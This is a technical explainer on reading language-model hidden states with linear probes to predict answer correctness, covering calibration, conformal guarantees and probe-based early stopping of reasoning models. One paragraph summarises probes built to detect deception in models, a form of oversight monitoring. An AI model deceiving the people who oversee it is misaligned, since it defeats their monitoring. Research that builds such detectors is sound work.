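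The researcher then fits one probe per layer. The simplest method is the difference of means. Let μ_right be the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly, and μ_wrong the average for the others. The probe's direction is

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

and the score of a new hidden state h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

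where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means that h lies on the "right" side of the midpoint. The score is not a probability, but it is enough to compute AUROC.

This method has no settings to tune and works with few examples, but it ignores how much each number varies within a group. Suppose one number in the hidden state differs by 2 between the groups on average but fluctuates by 10 within each, while another differs by 1 and barely fluctuates. The difference of means gives the first number twice the weight of the second. Logistic regression, the usual way to train the linear probe described earlier, can give the second more weight. With thousands of numbers and few questions, it can also fit chance patterns in the training set, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

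Kale tried both linear and nonlinear probes, and the linear ones consistently did best, even though a small neural network could pick up patterns that no single direction captures. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the difference of means because, if such a crude method works, the information must be present in a simple form.

### Choosing the layer

The researcher computes each probe's AUROC on the validation set, keeps the best layer, and scores that layer's probe once on the test set. Reporting the best test score across all layers instead would slightly inflate the result, since the top layer's score will be high partly by chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect for probes of spelling rather than correctness. Picking the best of twelve layers on the test data raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That increase is small, but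 it can be as large as the difference between two competing methods.

Early layers do poorly in all of these studies, but the best layer varies between them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that AUROC rises through the early layers and levels off around the middle of the model. In Kale's experiments, calibration was best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse towards the end, though he tested only every eighth layer. Liu and colleagues, who probed the first token of the answer, found that performance increased with depth. Ashok and May found that whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the dataset, with no general pattern. Each new model therefore needs its own search for the best layer, starting from about the middle.

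### A trivia probe on six models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied this procedure to six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer, trained the probe on most of the others, and tested it on the rest and on five other datasets. Three of these cover single facts: the birth year of a notable person, the country a city is in, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two are short sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and the GSM8K word problems.

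| Model | Layer used | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
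| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The figures are AUROCs for probes trained only on trivia questions. About 160 questions were enough for robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, without using the hidden states of the model whose correctness they were predicting. On TriviaQA, logistic regression on the text outperformed the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible method based on decision trees outperformed it for all six. This advantage disappeared on new kinds of question. On sums, logistic regression on the text had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.53, while the probes had 0.78 to 0.86. So the main evidence for reading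 hidden states comes from questions that differ from the training set.

Exceptions included medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the text classifier also beat the probe, and sums for Llama 3.3 70B, where the model's stated confidence scored 0.91 and the probe scored 0.84.

TriviaQA's variety seems to matter. Probes trained on one of the smaller datasets instead usually worked on that dataset but often failed on others. The directions learned from these datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that a probe trained on a narrow dataset learns cues specific to one kind of question.

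### The failure on word problems

On GSM8K, the probes trained on trivia were close to guessing, and training them on more trivia questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But the same probes worked well on short sums, so the difference between facts and arithmetic can't fully explain the result. The probes may work less well on problems that take several steps.

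Probes trained on GSM8K itself separated right from wrong answers with 65 to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the trivia probes. The hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness on these problems, and the trivia probes fail partly because they do not transfer to them.

The choice of layer also affects how well the probe transfers. The researchers chose each model's layer on trivia, which gave layer 76 for Llama 3.3 70B. Using layer 32 instead raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.98 on sums and from 0.50 to 0.63 on GSM8K. But finding the better layer requires labelled answers from the new dataset, which a team relying on transfer would not have.

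The models also performed far below their ability. They solved only 11 to 44% of the GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13%, although a model of that name solved 78% in the River-LLM experiments above. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference. Predicting whether a model can guess the answer to a word problem is a different task from predicting whether it will reach the answer by working through the steps.

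### "I don't know" and familiar names

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The researchers counted these replies as wrong. The questions that led to them had the lowest probe scores, lower than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. The probe had no separate label for abstention, so it seems to measure something like confidence. Counting abstentions as errors also makes the probe's task easier, because some of the errors it predicts are ones anyone could recognise from the reply.

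Individual cases fit this reading. The probe gave very high scores to the questions about Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's birth years, which Mistral 7B answered correctly. It also gave a very high score to the question about A. A. Milne, for which the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The question about the actor Jim Carter got a low score, although the model answered it correctly. A probe that responds to how familiar a name is will often be right about trivia, but it will miss errors about famous people.

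### Predicting the answer itself

Ashok and May used the same hidden state to predict the model's answer. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation and then choose a class, on 27 classification datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxicity and fact checking. A linear probe read the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32. If its prediction was confident enough, the system returned that class without generating anything. Otherwise the model wrote its explanation as usual.

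They set the threshold on validation data so that at least 90% of the accepted predictions matched the model's eventual answer, a simple form of conformal calibration. Like an exit classifier, this probe predicts agreement with the model's eventual answer rather than whether that answer is correct.

On average, the system avoided 65% of the model's forward passes, each of which produces one token, but it avoided only 4.7% on the dataset where it avoided the fewest. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 1.34 points. The model tended to be wrong where the probe mispredicted its answer, so a misprediction sometimes corrected an error, which may explain the small gain. But the user doesn't get the model's written explanation, which may be what they wanted.

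Ashok and May also trained probes on all but one of the datasets of the same type and applied them to the one left out. The system exited more often, which raised the saving to 81% but also raised the average loss in accuracy to 2.3%.

The method also works for other behaviour. For 83% of requests that might be malicious, the probe made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse, and it was right more than 90% of the time. It made confident predictions for 15 to 44% of questions that might have no answer, depending on the dataset. Predictions were less accurate when the model wrote longer outputs.

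When Ashok and May used probes to predict whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong, accuracy was close to guessing. They suggest that a probe can't detect errors that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise. The tasks differ in at least two ways that may explain why this result seems to conflict with those on trivia. Ashok and May reduced each question to two options, so a model could be right half the time by guessing. The model also wrote an explanation before answering, which could change the outcome after the probe had made its prediction. No experiment here separates the effects of these two differences.

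### Waiting for the first token

Liu and colleagues let the model begin its answer and read the hidden state at the first token, which takes little more compute than reading the question alone. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on hidden states from six models and report results for the best layer. The abstract gives an accuracy of about 75%, which is hard to interpret without the base rate. The table shows their results on TriviaQA, where "baseline" is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

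| Model | Baseline | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 70.2% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 67.9% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 0.77 |

Gemma 2 9B has the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. It answers most questions correctly, so a classifier can get nearly three quarters of the cases right by always predicting success. For the two Qwen models, the classifier's accuracy is about 20 percentage points above the baseline.

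On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. Errors on multiple-choice questions can therefore sometimes be predicted, at least when the probe reads the start of the answer.

These AUROCs are mostly lower than those of the trivia probes above, even though the classifier has access to one more token. The studies used different models, graders and classifiers, and Liu and colleagues had only about 5,200 trivia questions for training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which token is better. Training the same probe at both positions on the same answers would give a cleaner comparison.

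### Larger models and several layers

Most evidence on how probes scale comes from related tasks. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) trained probes to detect deception in 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in size, with a correlation of 0.81. In the six-model comparison of correctness probes, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than three of the four smaller ones.

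Nordby and colleagues also found that the best layer varies with the model and the type of deception, and that single-layer probes sometimes fail completely. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 78% on one test, to 0.91, so the single-layer probe had been close to guessing. Their explanation is that the relevant direction rotates gradually from layer to layer, so a probe at one layer captures only part of it.

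More layers mean more weights to train, and so more labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this on 20 models from five families. One of their tasks is to tell true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. For a probe that reads all layers and all tokens of Qwen2.5 models, they describe the error, defined as 1 − AUROC, by

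E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and B is a constant of 3,400. E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22) is the error that remains however many labels there are. With no labels the error is 0.5. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. Doubling the model's size cuts the remaining error by about 14%. The formula also fits the other four families, but with different constants, so a team can't use one family's constants to plan for a new one.

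A linear probe that reads one layer at the last token needs fewer labels to approach its best result than a larger probe does, but the larger probe overtakes it when there are many labels. Each correctness label requires the model to answer a question and a person or program to grade the answer. With a few thousand graded answers, a single well-chosen layer is therefore the natural starting point, and a combination of layers is worth testing if no single layer does well on the validation set.

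## Turning a score into a probability

A linear probe gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, but the score often doesn't match the share of answers with that score that are right. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that separate correct from incorrect medical statements, across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. The probes ranked the statements well, but their expected calibration error (ECE), which measures this mismatch, averaged 0.34. For one model, the best cut-off between correct and incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, depending on the writing style.

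The usual remedy is recalibration, which needs labelled answers that were not used to train the probe. Recalibrating on the training answers would give misleading results, because the probe has fitted some of their chance patterns and separates correct from incorrect answers better among them than it will among new ones.

### Three ways to rescale a score

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9 has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.2. The sigmoid turns a logit back into a probability, so a linear probe's logit is the total it computes before the sigmoid. Below, s is the logit of the original score and p′ is the recalibrated probability.

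Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T:

logit p′ = s/T

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) choose the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on the held-out labels. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps if high scores are too high and low scores are too low. Changing T can't correct a probe whose scores are all too high, because it can't move a score across 0.5.

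Platt scaling adds a shift:

logit p′ = a + b·s

Here b is a multiplier, not the constant in the probe's own formula. Suppose answers scored 0.9 are right 70% of the time and answers scored 0.6 are right 50% of the time. Temperature scaling can't correct both scores, because it always leaves 0.6 above 0.5. Platt scaling corrects both with a = −0.19 and b = 0.47. Applying Platt scaling to a linear probe gives another linear probe with every weight multiplied by the same number, so the probe still uses the same direction.

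Isotonic regression sorts the held-out answers by score and, without assuming a formula, finds the never-decreasing function closest to the labels in squared error. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can correct a rising curve of any shape, but here it assigns a probability of 0 based on one answer and a probability of 1 based on two.

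With limited data, the simpler methods tend to do better. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. For the medical probes, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.34 to 0.135 and isotonic regression only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05, a common upper limit for good calibration.

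### Why rescaling leaves the ranking alone

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A strictly increasing function preserves that order, including ties, so it can't change AUROC. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive b are both strictly increasing. A negative b reverses the order, which turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Isotonic regression can merge different scores, like the 0.4 and 0.5 above, so it can change AUROC slightly.

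*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) concludes that correcting a score and recovering distinctions hidden by the score are different problems. Rescaling can't separate answers that share a score, as with probe B. The paper also proposes a way to rescale output confidence without labels from the new questions. The method uses the predictions of a separately trained correctness probe in place of labels, and fits a never-decreasing function of output confidence to them. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors roughly cancel out among answers with the same confidence.

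### A different base rate

A probe calibrated on one model can be miscalibrated on another just because the second model is right less often. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The probe gives a score of 0.9 to 288 of the 800 right answers (36%) and 32 of the 200 wrong ones (16%). Of these 320 answers, 90% are right, so the score is accurate.

The second model gets only 400 of 1,000 questions right. If the same percentages apply, 144 right answers and 96 wrong ones score 0.9, so only 60% of the answers with that score are right.

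Bayes' rule gives the general correction. The odds that an answer with a given score is right are the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

odds(right given score) = odds(right) × P(score given right) / P(score given wrong)

In the first model, an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 9/4. In the second model, the starting odds are 2/3, and 9/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. If π is the base rate, then in logits

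logit p_new = logit p_old − logit π_old + logit π_new

This is Platt scaling with b = 1, and here a = −1.79.

The correction needs only one new number, the second model's base rate. A hundred labelled answers are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) uses a method that estimates the base rate from unlabelled data, but the original scores must be well calibrated.

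The correction also assumes that right answers have the same distribution of scores in both models, and that wrong answers do too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defends the equivalent assumption for medical diagnosis, on the grounds that a disease causes the same symptoms however common it is. The argument is weaker for probes, because being right doesn't cause a model's hidden state. A weaker model may also fail on a different mix of questions, and its errors may get different scores from the probe.

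The assumption can fail in medicine too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for predicting coronary artery disease. Its developers built it on patients of whom 31% had the disease, and other researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck, of whom 44% did. The base-rate correction would have raised the model's predictions for the Innsbruck patients, which were already too high.

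*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tests the correction across language models, using predictors that take the record of an agent's actions as input. Even with each new model's true base rate, the correction only partly closed the calibration gap. The overall gap fell from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure and from 0.019 to 0.017 for predictions of success, but large errors remained for individual models, such as a gap of 0.14 for GPT-5 mini.

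### A different scale

Suppose the second model represents correctness in the same direction, but its hidden states have twice the magnitude. If the probe's constant is 0, every logit doubles. A logit of 1 becomes 2, which raises the score from 0.73 to 0.88, and a logit of −1 becomes −2, which lowers the score from 0.27 to 0.12. The ranking is as good as before, but the scores are too extreme in both directions. Temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects this completely. If the constant isn't 0, it stays the same while the rest of the logit doubles, so the correction also needs a shift.

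### A different direction

Suppose that each hidden state consists of only two numbers, each with random variation of standard deviation 1, and that half the answers are right. In the first model, the hidden states average (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong answers. The best probe uses only the first number and has an AUROC of 0.92.

In the second model, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first number has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, so the old probe's AUROC is 0.5. Its scores still range from below 0.1 to above 0.9, and they look normal without labels. A new probe trained on the second model would use the second number and reach 0.92 again. Rescaling the old score cannot do this, because the old score contains no information about the second number.

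Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there are many more ways for such a mismatch to arise. In 896 dimensions, two random directions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0.

### Telling the three apart

A reliability plot of some labelled answers from the new model shows which mismatch is present. Each point represents a group of answers with similar scores and shows the share that were right against the group's average score, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide describes. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

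Fitting the Platt formula to the same answers summarises the plot in two numbers, the intercept a and the slope b. Medical researchers check risk models in a similar way, as in *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates*. The table gives a and b for the constructed examples.

| Change in the new model | Reliability plot | Intercept a | Slope b | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
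| None | On the diagonal | 0 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Base rate falls from 80% to 40% | Below the diagonal throughout | −1.79 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Logits double | Above the diagonal for scores under 0.5, below it for scores over 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged |
| Direction becomes perpendicular | Flat, at the base rate | Logit of the base rate | 0 | 0.5 |

The slope alone can't distinguish a change in direction from larger logits. If the direction in the two-number example turns by 60 degrees instead of 90, the fitted slope is 0.5, the same as when the logits double. But AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76 when the direction turns and stays at 0.92 when the logits double. A lower AUROC could also mean that the new model's hidden states contain less information about correctness. Training a new probe on that model shows which explanation is right, because the new probe recovers the old AUROC only if the information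 is still there.

Expected calibration error (ECE) alone can fail to reveal a change in the direction that predicts correctness. If the score becomes useless, Platt scaling fitted to it gives every answer the same probability, the base rate. ECE can then be low even though the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases of each outcome for a precise calibration curve. If a model is right 80% of the time, it takes about 1,000 labelled answers to get 200 wrong ones. With fewer cases, they consider it defensible to estimate only the calibration intercept and slope.

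### Reading a different layer

When rescaling can't help, another layer may contain a better signal. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found this for multiple-choice questions in languages other than English. They applied the logit lens, rather than trained probes, to every layer of models from eight families and took the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer.

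In English, the calibration of Llama 3.1 8B improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best at a layer after 24 of 32 and then got worse. The table shows results for this model and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, averaged over the languages in a translated version of MMLU.

| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya Brier | Aya AUROC |
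|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, temperature scaling | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 0.202 | 0.226 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.220 | 0.681 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.667 |
| Layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.684 |

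Temperature scaling did not change AUROC, and isotonic regression lowered it slightly. For Llama, switching to another layer raised AUROC by 0.07, which no rescaling of the last layer could have done. For Aya, switching layers improved calibration but not the ranking, and isotonic regression on the last layer improved calibration more.

A single temperature barely improved Llama's calibration because the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different languages. Its average confidence was 24% in Japanese, where it got 43% of the questions right, and 29% in Yoruba, where it got 27% right. To correct for this, the method in the last row averages, for each language, all the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, which requires labelled examples in every language.

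The ECE figures probably exaggerate the gains. Llama's best single layer cut ECE by more than a third, but the Brier score barely changed. Some of the ECE values are also hard to reconcile with the other measures. For Chinese, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.42 but a Brier score of 0.196, close to the 0.178 that Llama would get by always giving its overall accuracy, 23%, as its confidence. Gaps between confidence and accuracy that average 0.42 would normally produce a much worse Brier score.

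Zhou and colleagues suggest that English-centred training specialises the last layer for English. The gap in ECE between English and other languages fits this explanation. It was 18.5 percentage points for Llama but only 1.6 for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the explanation by changing how a model was trained.

### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration improves probabilities but gives no guarantee about the remaining error. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any score, including a badly calibrated one. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, called split conformal prediction. For a multiple-choice question and an error rate α of 10%, it works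 as follows:

1. Choose a measure of how badly an option fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives it.
2. Compute this measure for the correct option of each of n held-out questions, for example n = 500.
3. Sort the n values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the cut-off is the 451st smallest value.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

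The set then contains the correct option with probability at least 90%. This holds if the new question comes from the same source as the 500 others, because its value is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee still holds with a poor classifier, but the sets become too large to be useful.

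The 90% is an average over possible held-out sets and new questions, so it isn't guaranteed for each type of question. If 80% of questions are easy and their prediction sets contain the right option 97.5% of the time, the rate for the other 20% can be as low as 60%.

The coverage guarantee also does not apply specifically to the questions a system chooses to answer. Suppose a system answers only when the set contains a single option, which happens for 50 of 100 questions. If 40 of these answers are right and the other 50 sets all include the right option, coverage is the promised 90%, but 10 of the system's 50 answers are wrong.

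Ashok and May state the conformal guarantee for their probes, but the theorem doesn't cover their rule of taking the lowest threshold that reached 90% on the validation data. That rule leaves no margin for error, so a threshold that reached 90% by chance can fall short on new data.

### Learn then Test

A procedure by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, can limit the error rate among the answers a system accepts. It treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. The user sets a maximum error rate α and a probability δ with which the procedure may fail, for example 10% each. It then works as follows:

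1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient, before looking at the held-out answers.
2. For each threshold, start from the assumption that the true error rate among accepted answers is above α.
3. Count the n accepted held-out answers and the k wrong ones among them. Compute the p-value, which is the chance of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were exactly α.
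4. Go down the list while the p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first threshold that fails. Any threshold that passed before then is valid, and the most lenient one accepts the most answers.

The table shows a constructed example.

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Wrong | Error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 0.02 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 14 | 7% | 0.09 | Pass |
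| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 0.32 | Fail |

The system would use 0.90. At 0.80, the observed error rate is below 10%, but a true rate of 10% would produce one this low about a third of the time. The rule Ashok and May used would have accepted 0.80.

Testing many thresholds does not raise the chance of a false pass here, as it normally would. A false pass can occur only if the first threshold on the list whose error rate is too high passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

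The procedure guarantees that, for at least 90% of the held-out sets a team might have drawn, the chosen threshold keeps the true error rate at or below 10%. That rate is an average over all the questions the system accepts. Schuster and colleagues used this procedure to set their threshold for exiting between layers, and *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when a reasoning model can stop.

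### When the guarantees lapse

Both guarantees hold only if the new questions, hidden states and answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. A new model changes the hidden states and which answers are right, so the old model's guarantee no longer applies. In the base-rate example, 10% of the answers scored 0.9 were wrong on the first model and 40% on the second. A threshold certified on the first model could therefore let through wrong answers at several times the guaranteed rate on the second, without any warning. New kinds of question can also invalidate the guarantee, even if the model stays the same.

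*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on how far a guarantee can weaken when the data changes. The bound is for a method that decides when to stop an optimisation program, but the same reasoning applies to probes. The guaranteed probability falls by at most the total variation distance between the old data and the new, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. The bound helps little when accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, because the probability of a right answer then differs by 0.4. The distance is therefore at least 0.4, and a 90% guarantee drops to 50% at best.

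Restoring the guarantee requires repeating the procedure with labelled answers from the new model. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them are right. That number rises quickly if some of the accepted answers are wrong. If the probe's scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, there may be no threshold that passes.

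## Deciding when a reasoning model can stop

In exit by length, the system inserts the marker that normally closes a reasoning model's working, and the model answers from its working so far. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) did this at several points while Qwen3-32B worked on an arithmetic problem. The problem was to find how old the older of two people will be in ten years, given that their ages now are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162.

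| Tokens of working | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, and the full reasoning took 1,060 tokens. Stopping at 512 would have saved half of those tokens, but stopping at 256 would have produced a wrong answer. A stopping rule has to distinguish between these two points without access to the right answer.

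### Scoring intermediate answers

Reasoning models often state an answer, check it and carry on. Zhang and colleagues used these intermediate answers as possible stopping points. They split each model's trace, its full written reasoning, into paragraphs and started a new chunk at phrases such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to extract the answer from each chunk that had one and compare it with the answer key. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk with one.

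Their probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk. "Intermediate" therefore refers here to a position in the text, not to a layer. From the hidden state e, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(ReLU(e·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂)

W₁ reduces the hidden state to 16 or 32 numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the search over settings selected a linear probe, which omits this step.

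In most of the datasets, the stronger models' intermediate answers are mostly right, so a probe could get a low loss by favouring "right". The training loss therefore gives right answers a different weight:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [wα·y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a right answer, w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is a setting chosen by the search. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, 77% of the training answers were right, so w is 0.30. With the chosen α of 2, a right answer counts 0.6 times as much as a wrong one. This weighting also lowers the scores, so if the probe fitted the weighted data perfectly, answers that are right 80% of the time would score about 0.71 rather than 0.80.

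In practice, calibration was mostly good. The table gives the ECE for each model, with a separate probe for each dataset.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
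| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

AUROC was generally higher for larger models, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's probe exceeded 0.9 on AIME. The AIME figures are the least certain, because that test set has at most 30 problems. A poor probe can still have a low ECE. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe had an ECE of 0.03 but classified nearly every answer as right, including most of the wrong ones.

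The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues applied R1-Distill-Llama-8B's probes to other datasets. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |
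| Same as test data | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.07 |

On AIME, the GSM8K probe ranked answers better than chance, but its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. The base rate may explain part of this gap, since 71% of the model's intermediate answers were right in the GSM8K training data and only 35% in the AIME data. It can't explain all of it, because the probe trained on logic puzzles, where 44% were right, was even worse calibrated on AIME. Transfer also varied between models. A GSM8K probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an AUROC of 0.98 on AIME, though on only 104 answers, while a MATH probe for QwQ-32B scored only 0.55 on GSM8K.

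Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 percentage points below that peak a tenth of the way into the chunk, 10 points below halfway through and 5 points below at 95%. Always predicting "right" would have been correct for 77% of the training answers, so these accuracies alone are weak evidence that correctness can be predicted early. AUROC rose steadily towards the answer, which is better evidence that the signal builds up.

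### One trace and two thresholds

Suppose a probe gives the following scores to five intermediate answers in a trace of 2,000 tokens, and the right answer is 42.

| Tokens so far | Answer | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36 | 0.30 | Continue | Continue |
| 700 | 48 | 0.83 | Stop | Continue |
| 1,100 | 42 | 0.76 | | Continue |
| 1,500 | 42 | 0.93 | | Stop |
| 2,000 | 42 | 0.97 | | |

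The lower threshold saves 1,300 tokens (65%) but returns a wrong answer. The higher one saves 500 tokens (25%) and returns the right answer.

The system must decide when to stop from the scores alone. If the scores are calibrated, an answer with a score of 0.83 is wrong 17% of the time, one with 0.93 is wrong 7% of the time, and the final answer is wrong 3% of the time. Over 1,000 traces with these scores, the lower threshold would save 1.3 million tokens and give about 170 wrong answers. The higher threshold would save 0.5 million tokens and give about 70 wrong answers, compared with 30 if every trace ran to the end.

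Zhang and colleagues tested several thresholds with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. A threshold of 0.9 kept the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, while 0.85 used 24% fewer but lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers with similar token use. All these tests cut traces the model had already finished. A live system would also have to recognise where each intermediate answer ends.

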